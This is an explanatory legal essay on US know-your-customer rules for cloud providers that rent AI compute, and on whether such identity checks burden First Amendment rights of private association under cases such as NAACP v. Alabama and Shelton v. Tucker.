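# Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing and the right to associate in private

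## Background: rented computing power, identity checks and private association

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a business to establish who its customers are, and sometimes to report them to the government. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and the US government has recently begun extending them to companies that rent out the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers and report some of them. An export rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorized remote use as a condition of certain chip sales to China. Stan reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that a further rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to have a license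 for any data center that serves Chinese-headquartered companies above a set amount of computing power.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule is meant to identify who is behind an account. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's freedom to join with others for shared purposes, and the Supreme Court has long read it to protect, in some circumstances, the secrecy of who has joined. Whether a KYC rule for cloud computing burdens that freedom, and how strictly a court would examine the rule if it does, depends partly on how the cloud business works and partly on law much older than the cloud.

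### How AI developers rent computing power

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. It comes from specialized chips called AI accelerators, and a large data center holds tens of thousands of them. Building such a center costs so much up front that many developers rent compute instead, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and networking remotely, loads its own software and pays for what it uses. The company renting out the machines, called the operator, secures the building and keeps the machines running, while the customer decides what they do.

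Someone who subscribes to a chatbot is buying a software service rather than renting computing power, and Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider. A KYC rule for IaaS therefore covers people who rent the machines, whether to build a model or to host a website, but not the far larger number who only use what others have built.

The kind of rental that most interests AI regulators is the training run, one continuous use of compute to produce an AI model. Its size is a count of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Anyone who knows the hardware and the hours can put a ceiling on that count:

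operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use

A hypothetical customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could perform at most 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations. The actual total would be lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The operator can calculate the maximum with little more than its own invoices.

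### Why governments look to the operators

Governments could question AI developers directly, and some do. Heim and colleagues object that this relies on self-reporting by companies with growing reasons to obscure the results. A cloud provider keeps its own records of the same activity, so officials could compare them with the developer's account. Other industries already work this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities, and banks keep records and act to stop illicit flows of money.

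Several features of compute make it especially attractive to regulators. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a law-review note on the constitutional problems of such oversight, observes that compute is measurable, that a few firms hold much of it, and that it is directly tied to the infrastructure that large models need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Even the best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. A government can therefore learn a great deal about who is training large models from a few firms.

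The number of customers covered by such a rule depends on its threshold. Heim and colleagues favor a high one, aimed at workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which would exempt nearly all customers. A rule with a low threshold, or none, would also collect the names of renters other than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at about 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the top developers at probably under half. Some of the remainder serves its owners' other businesses, and the rest goes to other renters.

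### What an operator can and cannot see

Operators know a good deal about their customers before any government asks. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small operators and, between October 2023 and February 2024, interviewed people in the business. The table summarizes their findings.

| Kind of information | Examples | Do operators collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
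|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Measurements of single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some operators do | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
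| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No, by design | Operators normally cannot inspect it |

The identity file may contain more than the first row suggests, including government identity documents, tax numbers and cookies that show which sites a user has visited. It may also contain details of the people inside a customer organization, which begin to connect named individuals to a common project.

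The name on an account does not prove who the customer is, because customers can give false details or rent through a company that somebody else controls. The beneficial owner of an account or company is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name it is in. Banks sometimes even commission intelligence reports to find the beneficial owner of a high-risk customer, and Heim and colleagues think operators could use such methods for the few customers who rent on the largest scale. A KYC rule typically adds to existing practice a customer identification program, which is a written procedure for collecting, checking and keeping customers' identity data. A duty to report goes further because it requires the operator to give data to the government.

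An operator can often infer roughly what a customer is doing from the technical measurements. Tens of thousands of chips that run at a steady rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and hardly communicate with the internet are probably training a large model. Software can make this judgment automatically. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 workloads reached 95 percent accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. But researchers in this field had mostly run the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data center. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake can mean reporting the wrong customer to a regulator.

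The content of the work is much harder for an operator to see. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt what they store, and Lu describes how customers can hold the keys themselves, so that the operator stores data it cannot read. All three companies also sell confidential computing, which keeps data inside an isolated part of the hardware even while the chips process it. An operator may therefore know that an account trained a very large model in March without knowing what the model is for or whose writings were used to train it.

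But encryption does not hide who the customer is. The account still shows who pays, and the operator's logs still show the IP addresses from which people connected. This is the sensitive information for a claim about private association, and it is also what a KYC rule is meant to collect.

### The right to associate in private

The First Amendment does not mention association, but the Supreme Court has derived a right to it from the amendment's protections for speech, the press, assembly and petition. The Court reasoned that people who may speak alone may also join together to make themselves heard. Lawyers use the term "expressive association" for joining with others to speak, advocate or pursue shared beliefs. Someone who expects to lose a job if a group's membership list comes out may be afraid to join, so the Court has also recognized associational privacy, a protection against government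 demands to reveal whom one associates with. It first did so in *NAACP v. Alabama* in 1958, after Alabama, which was hostile to the civil rights organization, demanded its membership list.

The most recent decision in this line, from April 2026, concerned a subpoena (a legal demand for information) that New Jersey's attorney general had issued to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers. According to a summary by the Iowa Legislature, the state wanted donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and places of employment. All nine justices agreed that the demand had injured the group's right of association. First Choice could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026)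 explains. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in his opinion that demands for donor information can "chill" association, or deter people from it, even when they "contemplate disclosure only to government officials" (quoted in Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026). This bears directly on KYC rules because an operator's reports would normally go to officials and stay there, so the government cannot answer a First Amendment claim merely by promising not to publish them.

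People often confuse the right to associate in private with the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). A Fourth Amendment claim usually depends on whether the government intruded on something that a person could reasonably expect to stay private. If it did, the police generally need a warrant. Customer records have tended to fall outside this protection because of the third-party doctrine, which generally excludes information that people voluntarily give to a business.

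In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to the location records of mobile phones. Police had obtained from Google the location records of phones near a credit union at the time of a robbery. The majority held that this was a search even though the data was stored on Google's servers. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than phone numbers or bank records do, and that people do not share them in any normal sense just by using their phones.

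Before that decision, Lu expected the doctrine to leave records of compute use unprotected and encrypted content protected. That still seems more likely, because a name and a payment card on a cloud account look more like a bank record than a map of a person's movements. However, an analysis in the National Law Review suggests that the doctrine may continue to erode.

A First Amendment claim can succeed or fail independently of the Fourth Amendment question. It depends on whether a demand for names deters people from associating and whether the government has a good enough reason to make it, and it can arise where no search has taken place. The two amendments do protect some of the same interests. In *Chatrie* the Court repeated an earlier warning that even brief tracking can expose a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations".

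Operators may have their own First Amendment claim that a reporting duty forces them to speak. Lu considers that argument weak for names, IP addresses and payment details, which are plain facts that operators already record. She finds it stronger where a rule requires the operator to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously. A customer's claim to associate in private is separate, so a court could reject the operator's claim and still have to decide the customer's.

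### Levels of scrutiny

The stricter the scrutiny a court applies to a law, the harder the law is to defend. Most business regulation gets rational-basis review, which it survives if it is a reasonable means to a legitimate end. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws pass. Courts apply exacting scrutiny to compelled disclosure of associations. The disclosure must have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest, and the rule must be narrowly tailored, so that it burdens protected activity no more than its purpose reasonably needs. California's blanket demand for the names of charities' major donors failed this test in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

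A person can challenge a rule in general (a facial challenge) or only its use against a particular person or group (an as-applied challenge).

### Why an identity check raises the question at all

A KYC rule for compute can be seen as ordinary business regulation. The operator asks for a name and a means of payment, which it needs anyway, and the customer is typically a company buying a commercial service. Renting a server does not amount to joining a cause, and a bank that trains a fraud detector on 500 rented chips reveals at most that it is concerned about fraud.

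Suppose an exile newspaper, a religious charity and three university linguists pool their money to train a model in the language of a persecuted minority. Under know-your-customer rules, they fill in the same form as a bank would. Their file names the organizations that pay, the people who may log in and the places they log in from. An official who reads it has something close to a membership list, and some of the participants might well have stayed away if they had known he would read it.

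No court appears to have decided whether a rule of this kind burdens freedom of association. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit making that claim against the November rule or any other has become public. The nearest litigation is a nonprofit watchdog's suit against the Trump administration for records of its review of the most advanced AI models, which Law360 reports in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Any answer has to rest on precedent, mainly cases about membership lists, donor names and bank accounts, and much of the disagreement is over which of these a cloud account most resembles.

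## What the rules make operators collect and report

The newspaper, the charity and the three linguists who pool their money to train a language model might rent 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three weeks, which would cost about $65,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The rule that applies to the rental determines what the government could learn about them. Under the Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024, the operator would have to check who they were before opening the account, even for a free trial. The other rules and proposals apply only to much larger rentals. They also differ in what information the operator records and whether it ever passes that information on.

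### A proposal modeled on banking

The first federal step came in January 2021, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, because investigators had struggled to trace foreign hackers who rented American servers.

In 2023, no law required American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. Microsoft was by then calling for know-your-customer (KYC) rules for powerful AI, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out what such rules might contain. They used the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, as their model.

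Egan and Heim proposed a threshold counted in arithmetic operations. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified. The operator would keep a running count of each customer's operations and begin the identity check before the customer crossed the threshold.

Above the threshold, the operator would collect a company's proof of incorporation, tax number and articles of association, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would also collect full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The customer would describe in general terms what the computing power was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. The operator would check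 the answers against government registries in the United States and abroad.

Most of these files would stay with the operator, which would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile defined by officials. Some of the suggested warning signs are about money or scale, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute than leading models need. Others concern association directly, so a small number of customers could be reported because of the people they work with. A customer could match the profile because its board had significant ties to a country of concern, or because a director was affiliated with a research institution there.

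Egan and Heim also expected evasion. After banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a large project among several accounts or operators. Egan and Heim proposed that operators share information about customers, though they noted that antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Sharing could also reveal a customer's name to companies she never chose to deal with.

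### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) combined a customer identification program with reports on AI training. The program came from the 2021 order on hacking, and the reports came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The identity check begins with every customer, although people usually describe the proposal as a rule about foreigners.

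Before opening an account, the operator would have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese student in Boston would count. Under the proposal, a beneficial owner is any individual who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were U.S. persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. An American nonprofit effectively run by a foreign editor in Berlin would not be exempt.

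The operator would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a U.S. person, rather than accept the claim. Its written program would have to specify what identifying information it collected from each potential customer to do this. An American who wanted to rent a server under a pseudonym would therefore have to reveal her identity to the operator to prove that the rule did not apply to her.

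It is less clear whether the operator would have to keep her details afterwards. One clause requires a record of all information obtained through the identity procedures, but the list of mandatory records covers only foreign customers and owners. Another clause exempts verified American accounts from every other provision. That exemption is more specific and would probably prevail, so the operator would not have to keep her details, though nothing would require it to delete them.

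For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the minimum file would contain:

- the full legal name or every business name used
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for an organization, the country or state under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as card, account or virtual-currency wallet numbers
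- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The last item would require a continuing log, not just a form filled in once. If three people in three cities administered the linguists' account, the log would show roughly where each was whenever they worked on it.

Operators could verify identity through documents, other methods or both. If doubts remained about an organization, they would have to seek information about the individuals behind it, including those who signed for the account. Operators would also have to specify in their programs when they would refuse an account, allow restricted or monitored use during checks, or close an account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same kind of program, and an American operator would have to drop a reseller that failed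 to correct its faults.

The operator would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. It would also have to protect them from unauthorized access, for example by encrypting them, but could still share threat information with other operators.

The Commerce Department would not automatically receive this file. Each year, operators would certify their programs to the department, describe how they verified customers and report how many foreign customers remained unverified, with some details of those accounts. The stated purpose of the customer records is to "facilitate law enforcement requests", so the names would stay with the operator until an investigator asked for them.

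#### Reports on training runs

An operator would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's transaction that "results or could result" in the training of a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The duty depends on the operator's "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator could not avoid the duty by choosing not to ask. One of the department's examples is an American company that invests in a foreign company, partly through cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the money will pay for such a model.

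The report would contain nearly everything in the identity file, including payment details and the log of IP addresses. It would also give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the developer's security practices. It would list any theft of the developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or source code in the previous four years. An operator would normally have to ask the customer for much of this information. The department could then request more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the operator would again have 15 days to reply.

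The regulatory text sets no numerical threshold for a "large" model and leaves the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, combined with a minimum size for the computing cluster. The definition of a worrying capability is broad and includes generating or spreading "disinformation or misinformation", as well as finding software vulnerabilities and running cyberattacks. A foreign group could therefore appear in a report partly because of what its model might generate.

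The secretary of commerce could prohibit or put conditions on the accounts of a foreign person found to be using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The secretary could do the same to the accounts of foreign persons across an entire country where the problem was significant. Such a measure would last up to a year unless the secretary extended it. For operators that broke the rule, the maximum civil penalty would be at least $250,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Willful violations could bring a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

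The proposal would also let the secretary exempt an operator from the customer identification program if the operator ran a good enough system for detecting and stopping abuse. Factors in that decision include voluntary cooperation with law enforcement and membership in a consortium developing detection methods that preserve privacy. The exemption would not cover reports on training runs.

#### What remains of the proposal

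On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, but left in place his own Order 13984, the basis for the identity check. Commerce could therefore finish the identity check under the existing order, but would probably need a new order or another legal basis for the training reports. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the whole rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

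### California's bill and customers at home

California's SB 1047 had no exemption for Americans. The bill, which passed the legislature in August 2024, mostly covered developers of very large AI models, but one section set duties for anyone operating a large computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Initially, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or an existing covered model modified using a smaller but still very large amount of computing power. The cluster also had to be capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the combined rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips for the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

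Such a customer would have had to give its identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number. The operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale. It would also have had to log IP addresses and times of access, much as in the federal proposal, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

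The bill would not have required operators to report customers' names automatically. They would have had to keep appropriate records of their compliance for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request. Because the attorney general could have asked at any time, a promise that the file normally stayed with the operator would have given customers limited reassurance. But the bill would have covered only customers spending more than most charities or newspapers will ever have. SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that California enacted in 2025, did not revive the operators' duties.

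### The export rule of November 2026

Only one of the rules on remote computing described here is in force, and it works through export controls. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers those controls, did not treat renting out computing power as an export. That meant a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in a third country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the bureau's position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014.

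The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, in 2024 and again in January 2026. The bill would give the bureau explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology, but would not itself require identity checks. The bureau has now acted without waiting for the bill to become law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if the sender knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*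 lists 22 countries in the group.

The bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its account of the new section covers centers "wherever located". The difference matters less than it seems because a license is needed only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. If an American manufacturer delivers a chip to a data center in Ohio and the chip stays there, it has not been exported. The data center can therefore rent to a Chinese company without a license under this section, though other export rules may still apply.

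#### Checking who owns the customer

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the bureau adds up the points for all the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's work across several buildings run as a single system.

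It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined. Wiley Rein describe it as computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". If usage is added up across all covered companies, ten small customers could together exceed the limit, and an operator would have to establish who owns small accounts as well as large ones. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to comment on the threshold and the method of calculating the total before the January 19, 2027 deadline.

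Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule has no prescribed form. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. To identify a Chinese group's subsidiary, an operator needs some ownership information about everyone who rents on a large scale. An American laboratory that rents computing power in Malaysia may therefore have to disclose who owns it.

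The operator may also have to ask whom the customer is working for. According to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rule, the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere if it is known to train a model for a covered company, take part in the training or supply the company with a model. An ownership check would miss these relationships, so an operator would have to learn about its customer's partners to find them. That information is closer to what the membership-list cases were about than a name and a card number are.

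The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, if someone reports the use. 日本時事新聞 explains that the exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, sound or software, even if they also recommend things. The operator therefore needs to know what its customer is doing with the chips. It normally cannot inspect the work, so it will probably have to rely largely on the customer's own statement.

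#### Licenses and reports

The rules can also apply to chips already abroad. If a data center later starts providing significant computing power to a covered company, its owner or operator may need a license, even if it took no part in the original sale. A center that was already doing so has until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The bureau reviews applications case by case, and applicants will in practice have to disclose which companies they want to serve.

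The bureau believes some earlier rentals may already have been unlawful. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to the bureau, older controls apply where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of a center's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable.

The rule's new reporting section covers chip buyers more than renters. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files a report with the name, address and telephone number of every party to the transaction and of each ultimate parent, the destination, and the chips' ratings. The bureau expects the rule to add about 970 reports a year, net of those it abolishes, requiring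 440 hours of work, or less than half an hour per report.

The same rule removes an earlier way the bureau could get customer information. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that data centers applying for preapproved access to American chips might have to provide detailed information about their customers. Operators would have volunteered for that scrutiny to get chips faster, whereas they need the November license to serve certain customers at all.

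### When the operator may hand over the file

A duty to report customers can conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, when companies were beginning to send their data to outside firms for processing. The act covers services that offer computer storage or processing to the public, a description that fits cloud companies. With listed exceptions, it forbids these services to give records about a customer to the government, even if the records contain nothing the customer wrote.

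The exceptions depend on what officials want. A subpoena is enough for basic details, and many agencies can issue one without going to a judge. These details include the customer's name and address, session times, assigned network addresses, and the means and source of payment, including any card or bank account number. The government does not have to notify the customer. For other records, investigators generally need either a warrant or a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. Contents have stronger protection.

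The subpoena list covers much of the identity file in the 2024 proposal. The act therefore offers customers little protection once an investigator decides to look at them. A customer identification program would make the file more useful to the investigator, because it would contain a verified identity where today it might contain a false name and a prepaid card.

But the act makes it harder for operators to routinely send customer records to the government. A standing duty to report every large foreign training run involves no subpoena and no investigation of a particular customer. The act allows disclosure in some emergencies and when an operator needs to protect its own rights or property, but neither exception covers regular reports. An agency cannot remove a statutory prohibition by regulation, so the training reports in the 2024 proposal would have been open to challenge on this ground,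 even without a First Amendment claim.

Consent is the easiest way around the problem, since the act permits disclosure when the customer agrees, and operators could put a consent clause in their contracts. A customer might object that consent means little if the government requires every operator to demand it, and a court could well take that objection seriously. The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would loosen the limits on giving customer records to the government.

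The act restricts only what operators give to governments. Operators may generally share customer records other than contents with private parties, so the act would not stop companies from exchanging names, as Egan and Heim suggested they do. Egan and Heim's concern about antitrust law would remain.

### How large a customer has to be

The thresholds use different units. The 2024 training reports and the California bill count the total operations in a training run, while the November rule measures how fast the available chips can work.

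An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its rated speed, but about 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic during training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would therefore take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The bill would be about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, or about $210 million at $3. The customer would need around 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days.

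The November threshold of 12,000,000 points is much lower. Perkins Coie compares 790 million points to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which works out to about 15,800 points per chip, close to the rating of an H100. At that rate, about 760 chips would reach the threshold, at a cost of around $1.1 million a month. 日本時事新聞 puts the number at 2,500, but for chips rated at 4,800 points, one of the levels at which the controls on advanced chips begin. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, rated at about 36,000 points each, are enough.

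It would take 760 H100s more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The November rule can therefore affect companies far smaller than the leading AI laboratories, although only particular foreign companies and those who work for them trigger the license. In either unit, a fixed threshold also becomes cheaper to reach as chips improve. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review their threshold regularly because better training methods might justify lowering it, and better defenses against misuse might justify raising it.

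The linguists' three-week run would take about 4.6 × 10²² operations, less than one two-thousandth of 10²⁶. Their 64 chips have about a million points, a twelfth of the November limit. No rule with a threshold would apply to them. The 2024 identity check has no threshold, because its definition of a cloud service includes free trials and virtual private servers, small shares of a machine that people rent for a few dollars a month to run a website or mail server.

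| Rule and status | Whose identity the operator checks | Smallest rental covered | What the operator keeps | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (proposed 2023) | Any customer near the threshold, with its managers and owners | About the scale of GPT-4, an estimated $50 million | Personal details, company records, stated purpose | Reports on customers that match a high-risk profile |
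| Commerce Department's identity check (proposed 2024, apparently not finalized) | Everyone at first, then foreign customers and owners in detail | None; free trials count | Name, address, payment, contacts, IP log, for two years after closure or last use | Annual certification; customer files on lawful request |
| Commerce Department's training reports (same proposal; underlying order revoked 2025) | Foreign customers training large models | Left to later rules; Biden's order used 10²⁶ operations, about $140 million | As for the identity check | Identity file and details of the run, within 15 days |
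| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | American and foreign customers alike | Enough to train a covered model, generally above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Identity, purpose, payment, contacts, IP log; compliance records for seven years | Compliance records, if the attorney general asks |
| Export rule on remote access (in force since November 19, 2026) | Customers of overseas data centers, with their owners and those they work for | 12,000,000 points, about 760 H100s or $1.1 million a month | No fixed list; evidence of ownership and control | License applications; reports on exempt uses and certain chip sales |

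## Exacting scrutiny: how courts test forced disclosure of associations

The Supreme Court developed exacting scrutiny over more than sixty years, in cases about forced disclosure of a civil rights group's members, the organizations schoolteachers belonged to, and donors to campaigns and charities. The justices still do not fully agree on how strict the test should be.

### Alabama and the NAACP's members

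In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP from the state. It was a New York corporation, and Alabama required out-of-state corporations to register before doing business there. The NAACP had not registered because it believed the law did not apply to it. Before holding a hearing, a state judge ordered the NAACP to stop its work, and then told it to produce its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members.

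According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *NAACP v. Alabama*, the judge fined the NAACP $10,000 for refusing to produce its records. He offered to reduce or suspend the fine if the records arrived within five days and threatened to raise it to $100,000 if they did not. The NAACP then handed over nearly everything except the membership lists, and the judge imposed the $100,000 fine, more than $1 million in today's money.

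Robert Carter, who led the NAACP's legal team, argued that publicizing the lists would expose members to repression and economic reprisals, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Alabama did not dispute his evidence that members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. It answered that private citizens, not the state, had done these things. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for a unanimous Court in 1958, rejected this argument. He reasoned that the state shared responsibility for the result because private hostility could reach the members only after the state had forced their names into the open.

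Alabama had not forbidden anyone to join the NAACP, but Harlan still treated the demand as a restraint on association because people who expect to lose their livelihood if they are exposed will leave a group or never join it. He borrowed an example from an earlier case, a law requiring followers of certain religions or parties to wear armbands. Few people would think such a law harmless, even though it would leave everyone free to believe and to belong.

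The state could still have won if it had a good enough reason for demanding the names. It said it needed them to decide whether the NAACP was doing business in Alabama without registering. But the NAACP had admitted that it operated there and had offered to register, and a list of ordinary members would have added nothing. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, the U.S. Supreme Court therefore found no "controlling justification" for the deterrent effect of disclosure. The ruling covered only rank-and-file members. The NAACP had not objected to naming its officers and employees, and it had already turned over its business records.

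After the NAACP won the case, Alabama's highest court "again affirmed" the contempt conviction, reasoning that the U.S. Supreme Court had misunderstood which records the group had produced. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction a second time in 1959, but the NAACP could not lawfully operate in Alabama again until 1964.

### The Klan's membership roster

Thirty years before the Alabama case, the Court had upheld a law requiring this kind of list. New York's 1923 statute covered associations that had at least twenty members and required an oath. Each had to file its rules, its oath, and a roster of members and officers with the state. Anyone who stayed in a group knowing it had not filed committed a crime. The law exempted labor unions and established orders such as the Freemasons, and it was widely understood to target the Ku Klux Klan.

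George Bryant, a Klan member in Buffalo, challenged his arrest under New York's disclosure law and lost in *Bryant v. Zimmerman* (1928). He argued that the law took away his liberty and treated the Klan worse than other societies. The Court replied that the Klan used secrecy as a cover for intimidation and that New York could reasonably single it out. It also thought that putting members' names on file would discourage them from breaking the law, and it counted this in the statute's favor.

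Harlan distinguished *Bryant* rather than overruling it. He cited the Klan's record of violence and unlawful intimidation, and its refusal to give New York any information at all. The first distinction is more important, but it is a little uncomfortable, because officials in Alabama would have said that the NAACP was dangerous too. The cases differed because New York could point to what the Klan had done, while Alabama offered no comparable evidence against the NAACP.

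The Court made a similar exception in 1961, when it voted five to four to uphold a federal order requiring the Communist Party to register and list its members. A government board had found, after long hearings, that the Soviet Union directed the party. Both decisions support forced disclosure when the government has made findings about a particular organization, but they give much less support to collecting everyone's names to discover which organizations deserve suspicion.

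### An Arkansas schoolteacher's affidavit

A demand can also fail because it collects too much. In 1958 Arkansas required every teacher in its public schools and colleges to file an annual sworn list of every organization he had belonged to or regularly given money to in the previous five years. B. T. Shelton, who had taught in Little Rock for 25 years and belonged to the NAACP, refused to file the list, and the school district did not renew his contract.

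In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), every justice agreed that a state may investigate whether its teachers are competent and fit. Justice Potter Stewart also left open whether Arkansas could ask some teachers about all their associations, or all teachers about some of them. But the state could not require every teacher to list every association. A teacher's church, political party and professional society mostly had no bearing on how well he taught, and the law did not stop officials from making the lists public. Stewart wrote that a state may not broadly stifle personal liberty when it can achieve a legitimate purpose more narrowly.

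The vote was five to four, and Harlan, who had written the NAACP opinion, dissented. The dissenters thought a school board could reasonably want to know how a teacher spent his time, and they would have waited for proof that officials were misusing the lists. Nearly the same disagreement arose in 2021, over whether a court should step in because a demand is too broad or wait until somebody shows harm.

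### Campaign donors and petition signers

The phrase "exacting scrutiny" entered this line of cases in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to the federal campaign finance law passed after Watergate. The law required political committees to record the name and address of anyone who gave more than $10. They also had to report donors of more than $100 to the government, including each donor's occupation and place of business, and the reports were open to the public.

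The Court held that this disclosure burdened association, since some people would rather not donate than reveal their politics. It then required a "substantial relation" between the government's interest and the information demanded. It had used the same phrase in 1963 when it stopped a Florida legislative committee from searching an NAACP branch's membership records for Communists.

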